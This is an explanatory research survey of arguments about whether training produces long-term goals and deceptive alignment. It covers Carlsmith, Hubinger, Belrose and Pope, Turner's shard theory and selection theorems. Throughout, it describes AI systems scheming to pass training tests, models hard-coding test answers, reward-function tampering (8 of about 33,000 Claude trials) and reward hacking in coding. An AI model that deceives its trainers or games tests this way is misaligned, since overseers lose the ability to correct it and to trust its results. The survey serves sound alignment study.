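In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith considers where such objectives might come from. He uses "episode" for the period whose consequences affect the training signal. One possibility is that a goal extending beyond the episode arises by itself, since goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal has no five-minute limit. However, training penalises any long-term goal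 that reduces reward now. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would get a low score.

Programmers can also test for long-term goals directly. They can offer an agent the choice between gold coins in this episode and more gold coins later, and train against the second choice. Carlsmith thinks this is promising as long as the agent doesn't know that it is in training. Once it knows, it might turn down the later coins to pass the test, even if it has a long-term goal.

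Another possibility is that gradient descent creates the long-term goal because the resulting deception improves the score. Carlsmith doubts this, though he doesn't rule it out. Gradient descent responds to the effects of tiny changes in the parameters, and making a goal slightly more long-term may have no useful effect. In the grid, raising the weight of each later episode from 10 to 20 per cent of the one before doesn't change the best plan, because waiting is the better plan only above about 68 per cent. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. It is hard to see how a tiny adjustment to his brain could make him devote himself to the distant future. But such intuitions can mislead, as they did when people thought that small steps could never produce an eye.

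If deceptive alignment does arise, ordinary training may not remove it. The network's actions now depend on its model of the base objective, so changing its mesa-objective has almost no effect on the score. Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as "crystallizing" at this point. It may still drift at random or become simpler under a penalty on complexity. Alternatively, training may build the base objective into the mesa-objective before the network becomes deceptive, in which case the network would gain nothing from deception.

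### Why deception might be the easy solution

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that training will produce deception by default. It assumes that training is so demanding that a network can do well only if it fully understands what its programmers want. It then compares three kinds of network that all behave perfectly in training, likening them to people who follow the Bible for different reasons. The first has the intended objective built in, like Jesus, who has the same values as God. The second has a pointer to the objective (an instruction to find out what the programmers want and do that), like Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible says. The third acts on the objective only to serve another goal, like Blaise Pascal, who wants to avoid hell.

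The argument has two versions because nobody knows how much the path of training matters. In some experiments, networks that started from the same model and trained on the same data behaved quite differently on new tasks. In others, training reached much the same solution whatever happened along the way. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the path matters little, but thought deception likely either way.

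For the case where the path of training affects the result, Hubinger starts with a network that has learned rough proxies, such as a faulty detector for gold coins. As the network's world model improves, it comes to represent what training rewards more accurately than the proxies do. Training can use this knowledge to improve the score in three ways. It can correct the proxies one error at a time, but each correction brings a smaller gain than the last. It can replace them with a pointer to the right part of the world model, but the pointer is easy to get slightly wrong. His example is a duckling that learns to follow the first thing it sees, and so follows a person if it sees one first. Or training can turn the existing proxies into long-term goals, and the network's own planning will then lead it to do whatever training rewards.

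Hubinger thinks the last of these is the shortest route, since it makes full use of the network's knowledge without specifying the right goal anywhere. Carlsmith is doubtful about this step. The finished change would greatly improve the score, but gradient descent needs the intermediate stages to improve it too.

Where the path training takes doesn't affect the result, the argument is about simplicity. All three networks need a good world model and a good search procedure, so Hubinger compares only the lengths of their mesa-objectives. A network with the intended objective built in must contain a full description of it, and one with a pointer to the objective must describe where to find it. A deceptive network can have any long-term goal, including the one with the shortest description. Making the intended objective more complicated lengthens the first two descriptions but not the third.

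The size of this advantage is uncertain. A deceptive network needs an accurate representation of the training objective because it has to act on it. In Hubinger's account, all three networks can derive that representation from the same world model. An aligned network would then need only a good pointer to it, and the advantage of deception is the difference in length between that pointer and the simplest long-term goal. Hubinger said he didn't know whether this difference was ten bits or thousands. He thought a fairly modest change to training might overcome a gap of ten bits, while a gap of 10,000 might require a completely different method.

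A bias towards speed would work against deception, because a deceptive network has to derive the right action from an unrelated goal, which takes extra steps each time. Hubinger accepted this but expected developers to move away from such a bias, because it makes networks generalise badly. In one set of translation experiments, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

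Answering a question after his talk, Hubinger said that this clean story was almost certainly false and that real networks would probably be a mess. He guessed that deception was unlikely in language models trained only to predict text, because prediction is simple enough that training might instil it directly as an objective. He was more worried about training them further for something complicated, such as human approval.

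### Does counting goals tell us anything?

Another form of the argument starts from the number of possible goals. An aligned network needs a fairly specific goal to score well, whereas a deceptive network can score well with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more deceptive possibilities, and training should be more likely to find one of them. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He prefers a looser version, which says that a model could seemingly end up scheming in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to rule them out. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Overall, he estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that ordinary methods for training goal-directed systems would produce scheming, if the systems were sophisticated enough to do it.

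Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign a sum to every pair. A training set of 992 examples fixes only 992 of the answers, and almost every assignment that fits them is wrong nearly everywhere else. Yet networks trained on those examples generalise to new pairs.

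Networks can represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced them on purpose by rewarding networks for failing on a separate set of data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, and their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalise well. Ordinary training somehow avoids these solutions, so it can't be sampling at random from all the solutions that fit the training data.

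Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide a die roll into six results, the chance of a six is one in six, but if we divide it into "six" and "not six", the chance is 50 per cent. The first division works because manufacturers make dice to land evenly on each side, whereas nobody has made gradient descent choose evenly among goals.

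They reject the simplicity argument with another parody. A network that gives the same answer to every question outside the training set seems simpler than one that adds correctly, so simplicity should also favour bad generalisation. This parody is weaker than the first, because the network would have to store the 992 training answers as exceptions. At about 14 bits each, these would take more than 14,000 bits, far more than a procedure for addition. Simplicity, at least in the sense of short descriptions, therefore correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

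Several readers defended a corrected form of this counting argument, which counts parameter settings or programs instead of the functions they compute. If one function needs ten fewer bits than another, those ten bits can take any value, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings produce the shorter function for each one that produces the longer. This is the same ratio as in the simplicity calculation, and one commenter called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. By this count, networks should learn to add, because addition is simple. They might also learn a simple unintended goal rather than a complicated intended one.

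Another reader wondered what the counting still added to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. The number of wrong answers doesn't matter when the evidence strongly favours a small group of answers. The same reader pointed out that language models follow instructions in languages that their instruction training hardly covered, although there must be countless ways to follow instructions in English and fail in other languages.

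The reply was that deception is different from a failure to generalise. Evidence can favour the right answer about the coin, or about addition, because the wrong answers make different predictions. A deceptive network would take the right actions in training whatever its goal, so no training example counts against it. This is a good reply, but it applies only to systems already capable of deception. Successes with simpler networks are then weak evidence that deception won't occur, but the corrected count can't show that training will produce a deceptive network at all.

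*counting arguments in ai safety*, a 2026 post, states the general form of such arguments as a conditional claim that the larger group is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller one. The disagreement is then about whether such a reason exists, and Belrose and Pope offer two. Deep networks behave in some ways like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning involved in scheming hard to implement. Networks are also biased towards functions whose outputs change little with small changes in input, whereas a scheming network would have to change its behaviour sharply on subtle evidence that it was no longer in training. The depth argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning.

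Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, which seems too confident. Their objection defeats any argument that treats all goals as equally likely, including the strict counting argument, but not one that weights goals by how easily training finds them. Nobody has measured those weights well enough to support either 0.1 per cent or 25 per cent.

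Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a precise goal that training could get right or wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since both descriptions fit its behaviour in a pond where most black dots are flies. Belrose and Pope answer that the question has no definite answer and doesn't need one, so long as the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. For a trained network, this is reassuring only if the situations it meets later resemble those in its training.

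### Changing the learning algorithm

A network's weights depend partly on the base optimiser, which programmers can change without changing the reward. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have judged learning algorithms too much by their speed. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different algorithms can reach different ones. If the loss had a single lowest point, like a bowl, every good algorithm would end up there.

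One experiment compared three algorithms on small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Plain stochastic gradient descent moves each parameter according to its own effect on the loss. AdamW also rescales the step for each parameter separately. Shampoo partly accounts for how changing one parameter alters the effect of changing another. The networks learned three versions of the task in sequence, each with the image pixels scrambled in a different order. For each of ten random seeds, all three algorithms started from the same parameters.

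The networks trained with Shampoo retained more of what they had learned from the earlier versions. They also encoded the images more compactly, using fewer dimensions. In a second test, networks learned the digits two at a time. With Adam, a close relative of AdamW, the network was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs and represented different digits more distinctly.

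Programmers can also design an algorithm to favour a particular kind of solution. Pascanu and colleagues describe one that multiplies each parameter's update by a power of the parameter's own size. If the power is 1, a parameter of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a parameter of 1 for the same gradient. Small parameters therefore tend to stay small, and programmers can delete many of them after training with little effect on performance. Learning is slower, but the resulting network is much sparser.

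These examples concern memory and representation in small networks, none of which had a measurable goal. They make it plausible that the learning algorithm could affect whether a network learns a proxy or the intended objective, but they don't show which algorithms would favour which outcome. Pascanu and colleagues also concede that a programmer might get the same effect by rewriting the network's parameters in another form, without changing the algorithm.

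Their distinction between what a network can represent and what training can reach matters more for the argument about goals. Some recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but gradient descent may never find the parameters for many of them, because the path there crosses regions where the gradient almost vanishes. The same could be true of objectives. A count of every goal a network could represent would then include many that no training run would produce, and a different training algorithm could change which goals are reachable.

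## The case that training builds many local dispositions and no single goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a network can go through this process without ever wanting reward. He rejects the idea that a network has one overall goal and that training determines its content, which arguments about the number or simplicity of possible goals usually assume.

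His example is eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Most of these thoughts were about pizza and friends, so the person mainly becomes more inclined to seek pizza and friends. Someone who went out thinking about their own reward circuitry would strengthen that thought too.

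### One policy-gradient update

Turner's argument is mainly about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes each parameter w by

Δw = α × R × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, R is the reward and α sets the step size. The derivative measures how much a small increase in w would have raised the log of that probability.

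Suppose a robot can either grab or walk on. Three internal signals, each 0 or 1, affect its choice. T is 1 when rubbish is in view, B is 1 when the room is blue, and P is 1 when the network predicts that a person will press a reward button. The probability of grabbing is σ(w_T·T + w_B·B + w_P·P), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). All three weights start at 0, so at first the robot grabs half the time. When it grabs, the derivative for each weight is the signal multiplied by one minus the probability of grabbing.

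The robot sees rubbish in a blue room, happens to grab it, and earns a reward of 1. With α = 1, w_T and w_B each rise by 0.5. The network made no prediction about the button, so w_P doesn't change. Later the robot grabs in an empty blue room and receives a reward of −1. It had a 62 per cent chance of grabbing there, so w_B falls by 0.38.

| After | w_T (rubbish) | w_B (blue room) | w_P (predicted reward) |
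|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewarded grab in a blue room | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalised grab in an empty blue room | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 |

The robot is now disposed to grab when it sees rubbish, and has a slight leftover tendency to grab in blue rooms. R appears only in the update rule, where it sets the size and direction of the change, and the robot never receives it as an input.

However, if P had been 1 during the first grab, w_P would also have risen by 0.5, as much as w_T. Whether the algorithm strengthens concern for rubbish, reward or both depends on which signals are active at the time, and so on what the network has already learned to represent. Turner had written as though reward only strengthened existing computations. He later corrected his essay, because an update can also create a new influence, as it did here with weights that started at zero.

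### Could the network come to want reward anyway?

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. One argument for expecting such agents is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the red door in a maze. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but humans don't generally pursue it.

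Another argument relies on theorems guaranteeing that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but these theorems assume that the agent explores far more thoroughly than any real agent would. If they applied to people, Turner says, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there and take it. An agent that already cares about clearing rubbish also has a reason not to press a button that gives it reward, because doing so would train it to press buttons and would not clear any rubbish.

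Turner's claim is narrower than his title. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, and suspects that the answer depends on how much of the computation is search at run time. If programmers build a planner that searches for high predicted reward, then reward is its target under any interpretation.

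*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the metric used to measure success during learning. In a system that keeps learning, as humans do, both operate at the same time.

By 2025 Turner considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022, though he still doubted that it would arise spontaneously. In 2022 he had mostly imagined robots that learn from scratch, which would care about other things before they had any concept of reward. A language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so in the example above P might well be 1 from the start.

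Turner doesn't count ordinary cheating as evidence against his view. Language models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, but they can do this without aiming for the reward signal itself. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong drive to tamper in that model. It is weaker evidence about reward optimisation in general, because a model could choose its answers to get reward without tampering, and Turner concedes that nobody knows how to test for this reliably.

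### Shard theory

If reward strengthens whatever was active, a network trained in many situations may end up with many separate dispositions. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, which began as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. When a friend smiles at someone's joke, for example, the resulting reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell the joke. Over time these thoughts become a "friendship shard", which affects decisions mainly when friends are around.

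Several shards can be active at once, each making certain actions more likely. The weights in the robot example are a very simple version of this influence. Rubbish in view has a weight of 0.5 towards grabbing, and a blue room has a weight of 0.12. Shards in a large network could be far more sophisticated. The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* suggests that they might be intelligent enough to negotiate with one another, and that this could explain why people act against their own better judgement.

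On AXRP, Filan introduced shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. Hubinger and colleagues instead compared gradient descent with evolution.

In this account, the order of experience, the features a network already has, and credit assignment (how learning decides which computations were responsible for a reward) matter more than description length, the structural pressure in the simplicity argument. Turner gives the example of someone who already runs away from wolves and then meets a bear. Learning can easily extend the existing response to large furry animals in general, which may take less change than building a separate response to bears. Order matters because early dispositions affect which situations the agent enters later. Turner would keep the reward button away from an AI until it can predict the effects of pressing it,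 just as parents would keep cocaine out of a crib.

Shard theory may overstate how local learning is, even in people. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience and finds that its emphasis on context fits some types of learning, such as conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may allow learning in one setting to affect a person's values in others. For example, someone who decides to be more honest may change their behaviour at work and at home at the same time.

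### Are goals only descriptions of behaviour?

Belrose and Pope go further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They contrast "goal realism", which treats a goal as a real part of a system that explains the system's behaviour, with "goal reductionism", which treats talk of goals as a way of categorising behaviour. On the reductionist view, a network learns many context-dependent heuristics, which people may or may not find useful to summarise as a goal.

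Goal realism is most natural if a network has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this design because it is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully flexible engine must retain information that is irrelevant to its present goal but might be useful for another. For example, a network that only has to win at chess does not need information about how to lose on purpose.

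They also argue that an explicit internal objective might explain little about a system's behaviour. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to propose N plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches using a represented criterion, so it seems to meet the strict definition of a mesa-optimiser. If N is small, its behaviour depends mostly on what the language model tends to propose. If N is enormous, it will find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room for ever without operating. Belrose and Pope doubt that it would ever blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits, since training a classifier on past medical plans gives no reason to expect it to score such a plan best.

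This example shows that a system can represent a criterion without flexibly pursuing the outcome the criterion is named after. But the hospital system scores plans by how closely they resemble past plans. A system that scored plans by using a good world model to predict their consequences might well rate a drastic plan highest.

One reader defended describing systems in terms of goals with the example of a chess program. We could describe the program with a giant table of behaviours, such as castling in one position and taking a bishop in another, but saying that it is trying to win is much shorter and lets us make similar predictions. A reductionist can accept the shorter description, but must then explain why it works so well.

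Belrose and Pope also say that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. This is plausible, but it doesn't remove the problem of the red doors, because we still don't know which of the two agents we have, whether we call the difference between them a goal or a pattern of behaviour. Belrose later clarified that the attack on goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of the indifference principle, so the case against counting arguments doesn't depend on that attack.

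If the reductionists are right about a particular network, there may be no fact about which mesa-objective it has. The network might act as though it valued doors in one kind of maze and red things in another, with nothing inside it to determine which of these is its objective. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises Turner's objection to the strategy of writing down exactly what we want as a loss function and then getting the AI to care only about optimising it. He thinks each step is either needlessly difficult or rests on an unnecessary assumption. Turner concludes that developers should instead ask what kinds of thinking each reward will strengthen.

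### Do the dispositions merge?

Turner doesn't expect shards to stay in conflict forever. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds and keeps daydreaming about dogs while it works. Suppose it earns one diamond an hour but loses two hours of a ten-hour day to daydreams, which don't help any dogs. It ends the day with eight diamonds. If it instead worked for nine hours and spent one with a dog, it would have nine diamonds and the dog would benefit too, so both shards favour the change. An agent able to modify itself would therefore tend to remove such waste, and Turner accepts that many shard-based agents would end up maximising something like a single utility function (a consistent scoring of outcomes).

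This argument doesn't determine the utility function. Eight and a half hours of work and an hour and a half with the dog would also beat daydreaming on both counts. The final balance depends on how strong each shard is when the trade-off between them becomes fixed, and that strength depends on the agent's training. A single mesa-objective could then exist, but only late in the agent's development.

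Turner's statements about diamonds fit this picture. Replying to *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he argued that an agent with a strong diamond shard would reject any utility function that produced no diamonds, because it would judge the function by its effect on diamonds. Yet in a note added to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he called it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that settles on optimising a single quantity such as diamonds. He expects the diamond shard to survive as one value among several. Shard theory still largely lacks an explanation of how the shards would negotiate, as people sympathetic to it admit.

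*Broad picture of human values* tries to combine shards with the opposite intuition, that all humans share one stable utility function at a very abstract level. It calls its result speculative.

Training may also push towards more unified motivations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) considers a network in a new training environment where it has no suitable heuristic but can predict which actions would earn reward. Reinforcement learning will then strengthen whatever general motivation led it to act on that prediction. Each new environment strengthens the same general motivation, whereas a narrow heuristic is strengthened only where it applies. Varied training therefore makes highly piecemeal motivations less likely.

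The same post gives reasons why a mixture might survive. Developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as automated tests and a model that grades answers, and one motivation for each could be enough. A time penalty would also favour context-specific heuristics over a general goal.

Long tasks are a more serious test of this case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that advanced systems could learn internally represented goals that generalise beyond the situations used to fine-tune them. In a project lasting weeks, a system must direct many different activities at one result, which separate reflexes couldn't do. But that result can come from the user's request, as it can with written reasoning, so training on long tasks seems to favour pursuing one goal within a task more clearly than it favours having a permanent goal across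 tasks.

Reflection could have a larger effect. A system that reasons about its own conflicting motives may reach conclusions far from anything in its training, and it can keep them with even a limited memory. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the 2025 post, acknowledges that the model's most important omission is reflection and deliberation.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* agreed that the language models of its time contained no unified inner planner, but took this as a sign that they were not yet generally intelligent. On this view, almost no evidence from existing systems could count against the expectation of a single goal, so the reply becomes less persuasive as systems grow more capable without showing one.

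A language model may also be unified without having a single objective. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A character can be recognisably the same in a legal discussion and a coding task while caring about many things. If this is right, reinforcing one response could shift the whole character, and the dispositions would be much less local than the robot example suggests.

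### Safety and possible tests

A network without a single goal might be safer, because a bad disposition might affect only some situations. But the 2025 post warns that some mixtures of motivations would lead a network to favour taking over the world if the opportunity arose, while others would lead to behaviour much like that in training. It cites an experimental model from Anthropic that cheated for reward in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem. A bundle of dispositions is therefore likely to be harder to predict from a limited set of tests, and safer only if the dispositions that matter most are good.

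Turner has said that, to count against his claim about reward, a published result would have to show a system choosing more reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The system must have been trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and not told to maximise reward, and it must also try to influence the reward signal itself. This test is demanding, and a system that does not meet it could still have one coherent goal of another kind.

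Evidence against the broader view would have to come from inside the network. If changing one small component made a system competently pursue a new goal in many unrelated situations, the system would have something very like a goal slot. If researchers instead had to change a different component for each kind of situation, that would be evidence for shards. Researchers have begun to look for such components in networks that solve mazes or play Sokoban, but these networks are far simpler than a language model.

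## The case that competence and selection force goals into being

Some arguments about learned goals start from what any system needs to do a hard job well, or to stay in use for long, rather than from what its reward favours. If a goal were necessary, a system that began as a loose bundle of dispositions couldn't stay that way as it became more capable, and the choice of reward would affect at most what the goal was about.

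### The good regulator theorem

An early result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that modelling a system is necessary for controlling it. They consider a regulator, such as an airport control tower, and the rest of the system, such as the aircraft. An event S in the system and a response R from the regulator together determine an outcome Z. They define regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which measures how much they vary.

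Suppose half of all nights are cold. A room stays at 20 degrees on mild nights, but on cold nights it falls to 12 unless the heater is on. If a controller tosses a coin on cold nights to decide whether to heat, the room is at 20 degrees on three nights in four, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. If the controller always heats on cold nights, the entropy is zero. The proof shows more generally that if a regulator gives two responses to the same event and they lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by shifting probability from one response to the other. If they lead to the same outcome, it can drop one without changing the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each event.

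In Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, a "model" is only a fixed rule that maps events to responses. They nevertheless concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a 2024 post, reports that their paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it proves what its title claims.

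The good regulator theorem probably doesn't show that a competent regulator needs an internal model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that copied the state to its output would count as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) observes that a regulator that gave the same response to every event would count too. Researchers in artificial life have also built simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model.

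An outcome can also have low entropy and be bad. A reader in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Fixing the good regulator theorem* imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. If cleaning works on 70 per cent of days, the state of the streets has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the regulator does nothing, the streets are always filthy and the entropy is zero, so doing nothing is optimal by this measure. Wentworth replied that one can choose the outcome variable so that low entropy corresponds to high utility, but he agreed that the original proof doesn't work with that choice. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), removes a different restriction by letting chance affect the outcome.

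### A memory that must serve many tasks

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator information in two stages and penalises it for the memory it uses in between. A robot, for example, might look at the sky each morning, store a note, and learn only at noon what it has to do. Dark cloud means a 90 per cent chance of rain, a red sky or high thin cloud means 70 per cent, and a clear sky means 10 per cent. If the robot only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, the note can be a single yes or no. If it might instead have to bet on rain at various odds, the note must also distinguish 90 per cent from 70. But the note never needs to distinguish a red sky from high thin cloud, because no bet on rain depends on the difference.

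In general, the regulator sees data X, stores a memory M, then sees further data Y, which determines the task, or "game". Wentworth assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions by expected utility and that M holds no more information than those decisions require. He also assumes that the games are varied enough that, whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one game has a different best strategy under each. M must then correspond exactly to P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's possible states S given X.

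In the proof, if two observations imply the same probabilities, the same strategy is best after both, so storing the difference between them would waste memory. If they imply different probabilities, some game requires a different strategy after each, so the memory must distinguish them. Wentworth compares this to the 2019 compression argument, in which an information bottleneck can favour a mesa-optimiser.

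In a neural network, X could be the training data, M the parameters and Y a new input. One reader inferred that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models, perhaps for something resembling expected utility maximisation. Wentworth broadly agreed but said that each application would need careful setting up. The theorem can't support the part about utility, because it assumes expected utility maximisation. Its assumption about memory is also demanding, since a large network with spare room can store the difference between a red sky and thin cloud without discarding other information.

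### Selection theorems

Wentworth has proposed a research programme on what he calls selection theorems. Each theorem starts from a selection pressure, such as natural selection, competition between firms or the training of a network, and establishes something about the internal structure of whatever survives it. One result could apply to an animal, a firm and a neural network, because it depends on what is selected for and not on how the system came about. The ideal theorem here would show that selected systems must contain a goal, a world model and a way of using the model to pursue the goal.

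Existing theorems supply parts of this argument. Representation theorems, such as one by the statistician Leonard Savage, show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Competition might favour such agents, since inconsistent choices can waste resources. But these theorems establish only an objective that describes the agent's behaviour, which the agent may not represent internally. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, and that most current AI systems don't satisfy the axioms. Theorems about an agent's internals, such as those in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, have so far concerned memory and prediction, not goals.

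### Competence at many goals requires a world model

Richens and colleagues prove the clearest result about an agent's internals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent always sees the current state. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

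The agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, with no randomness. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. So if the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem states that its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

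|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with probability 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and half that at depth 401. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it meets the condition at great enough depth. Rare events are an exception, because the bound can exceed the probability. At depth 101, the bound for an event with probability 0.001 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event.

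An observer can extract the model by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left, push the door 20 times and see it open at most r times, or turn right, push the door 20 times and see it open more than r times. When r is 0, turning right is much the better bet, and when r is 20, only turning left can succeed. The observer raises r from 0 one step at a time until the agent switches from right to left. The best agent switches at r = 6, because the door has a 61 per cent chance of opening six times or fewer but only a 42 per cent chance of opening five times or fewer. Dividing 6 by 20 gives the door's probability, 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

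The result depends on long-term goals. An agent that only has to bring about a state at the next step needs to know only which action makes that state most likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on different amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth of goals that the agent could handle. This suggests the theorem may be relevant in practice, but the environment was tiny.

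*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomise, simpler goals are enough. With the sticky door, an agent should bet on one opening rather than four failures in a row, but not rather than three. Those two choices place the probability of the door opening between about 0.28 and 0.32.

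The extension to environments that the agent can't fully see is less impressive than it sounds. Cifuentes defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it. With unlimited time, moving at random after its first choice is then as good as anything else. Cifuentes concedes that the result might be false if slow success counted for less. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent wouldn't need to know the hidden state.

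A world model is not a goal. A map of a city lets someone plan a route to the station or the airport, but it doesn't make them want to go to either. Richens and colleagues present their result as the third of three related problems. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to find a goal, and their method uses a policy and a goal to find a model. The observer supplies every goal in their method, so an agent that will pursue any of them competently has, if anything, shown no preference of its own.

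The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. The observer sees only the agent's choices, so a huge table listing a good choice for every goal and history would pass the test as well as a planner would. The theorem does support one premise of the argument for deceptive alignment, that a generally capable system will know a lot about how its world works, but it does not explain where a persistent goal would come from.

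### Patterns that cause their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to predict which motivations will drive a deployed AI system. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* restates it in terms of cognitive patterns, which are parts of a system's thinking that can influence what it does. Each pattern leads to actions, and one possible consequence of those actions is that the pattern keeps or gains influence after training, when people deploy the system. The model predicts that the patterns whose actions do most to bring this about are the most likely to have influence in deployment.

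Selection can make a trait common even if the training reward never favoured it. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate systems with identical training rewards, and ten of them tend to agree with whoever is reviewing them. Reviewers keep 60 per cent of the agreeable systems and 20 per cent of the others, and the developer bases the next generation on the survivors. If reviewers keep the same proportions each time, the agreeable share rises from 10 per cent to 25 per cent after one round, 50 per cent after two and 75 per cent after three.

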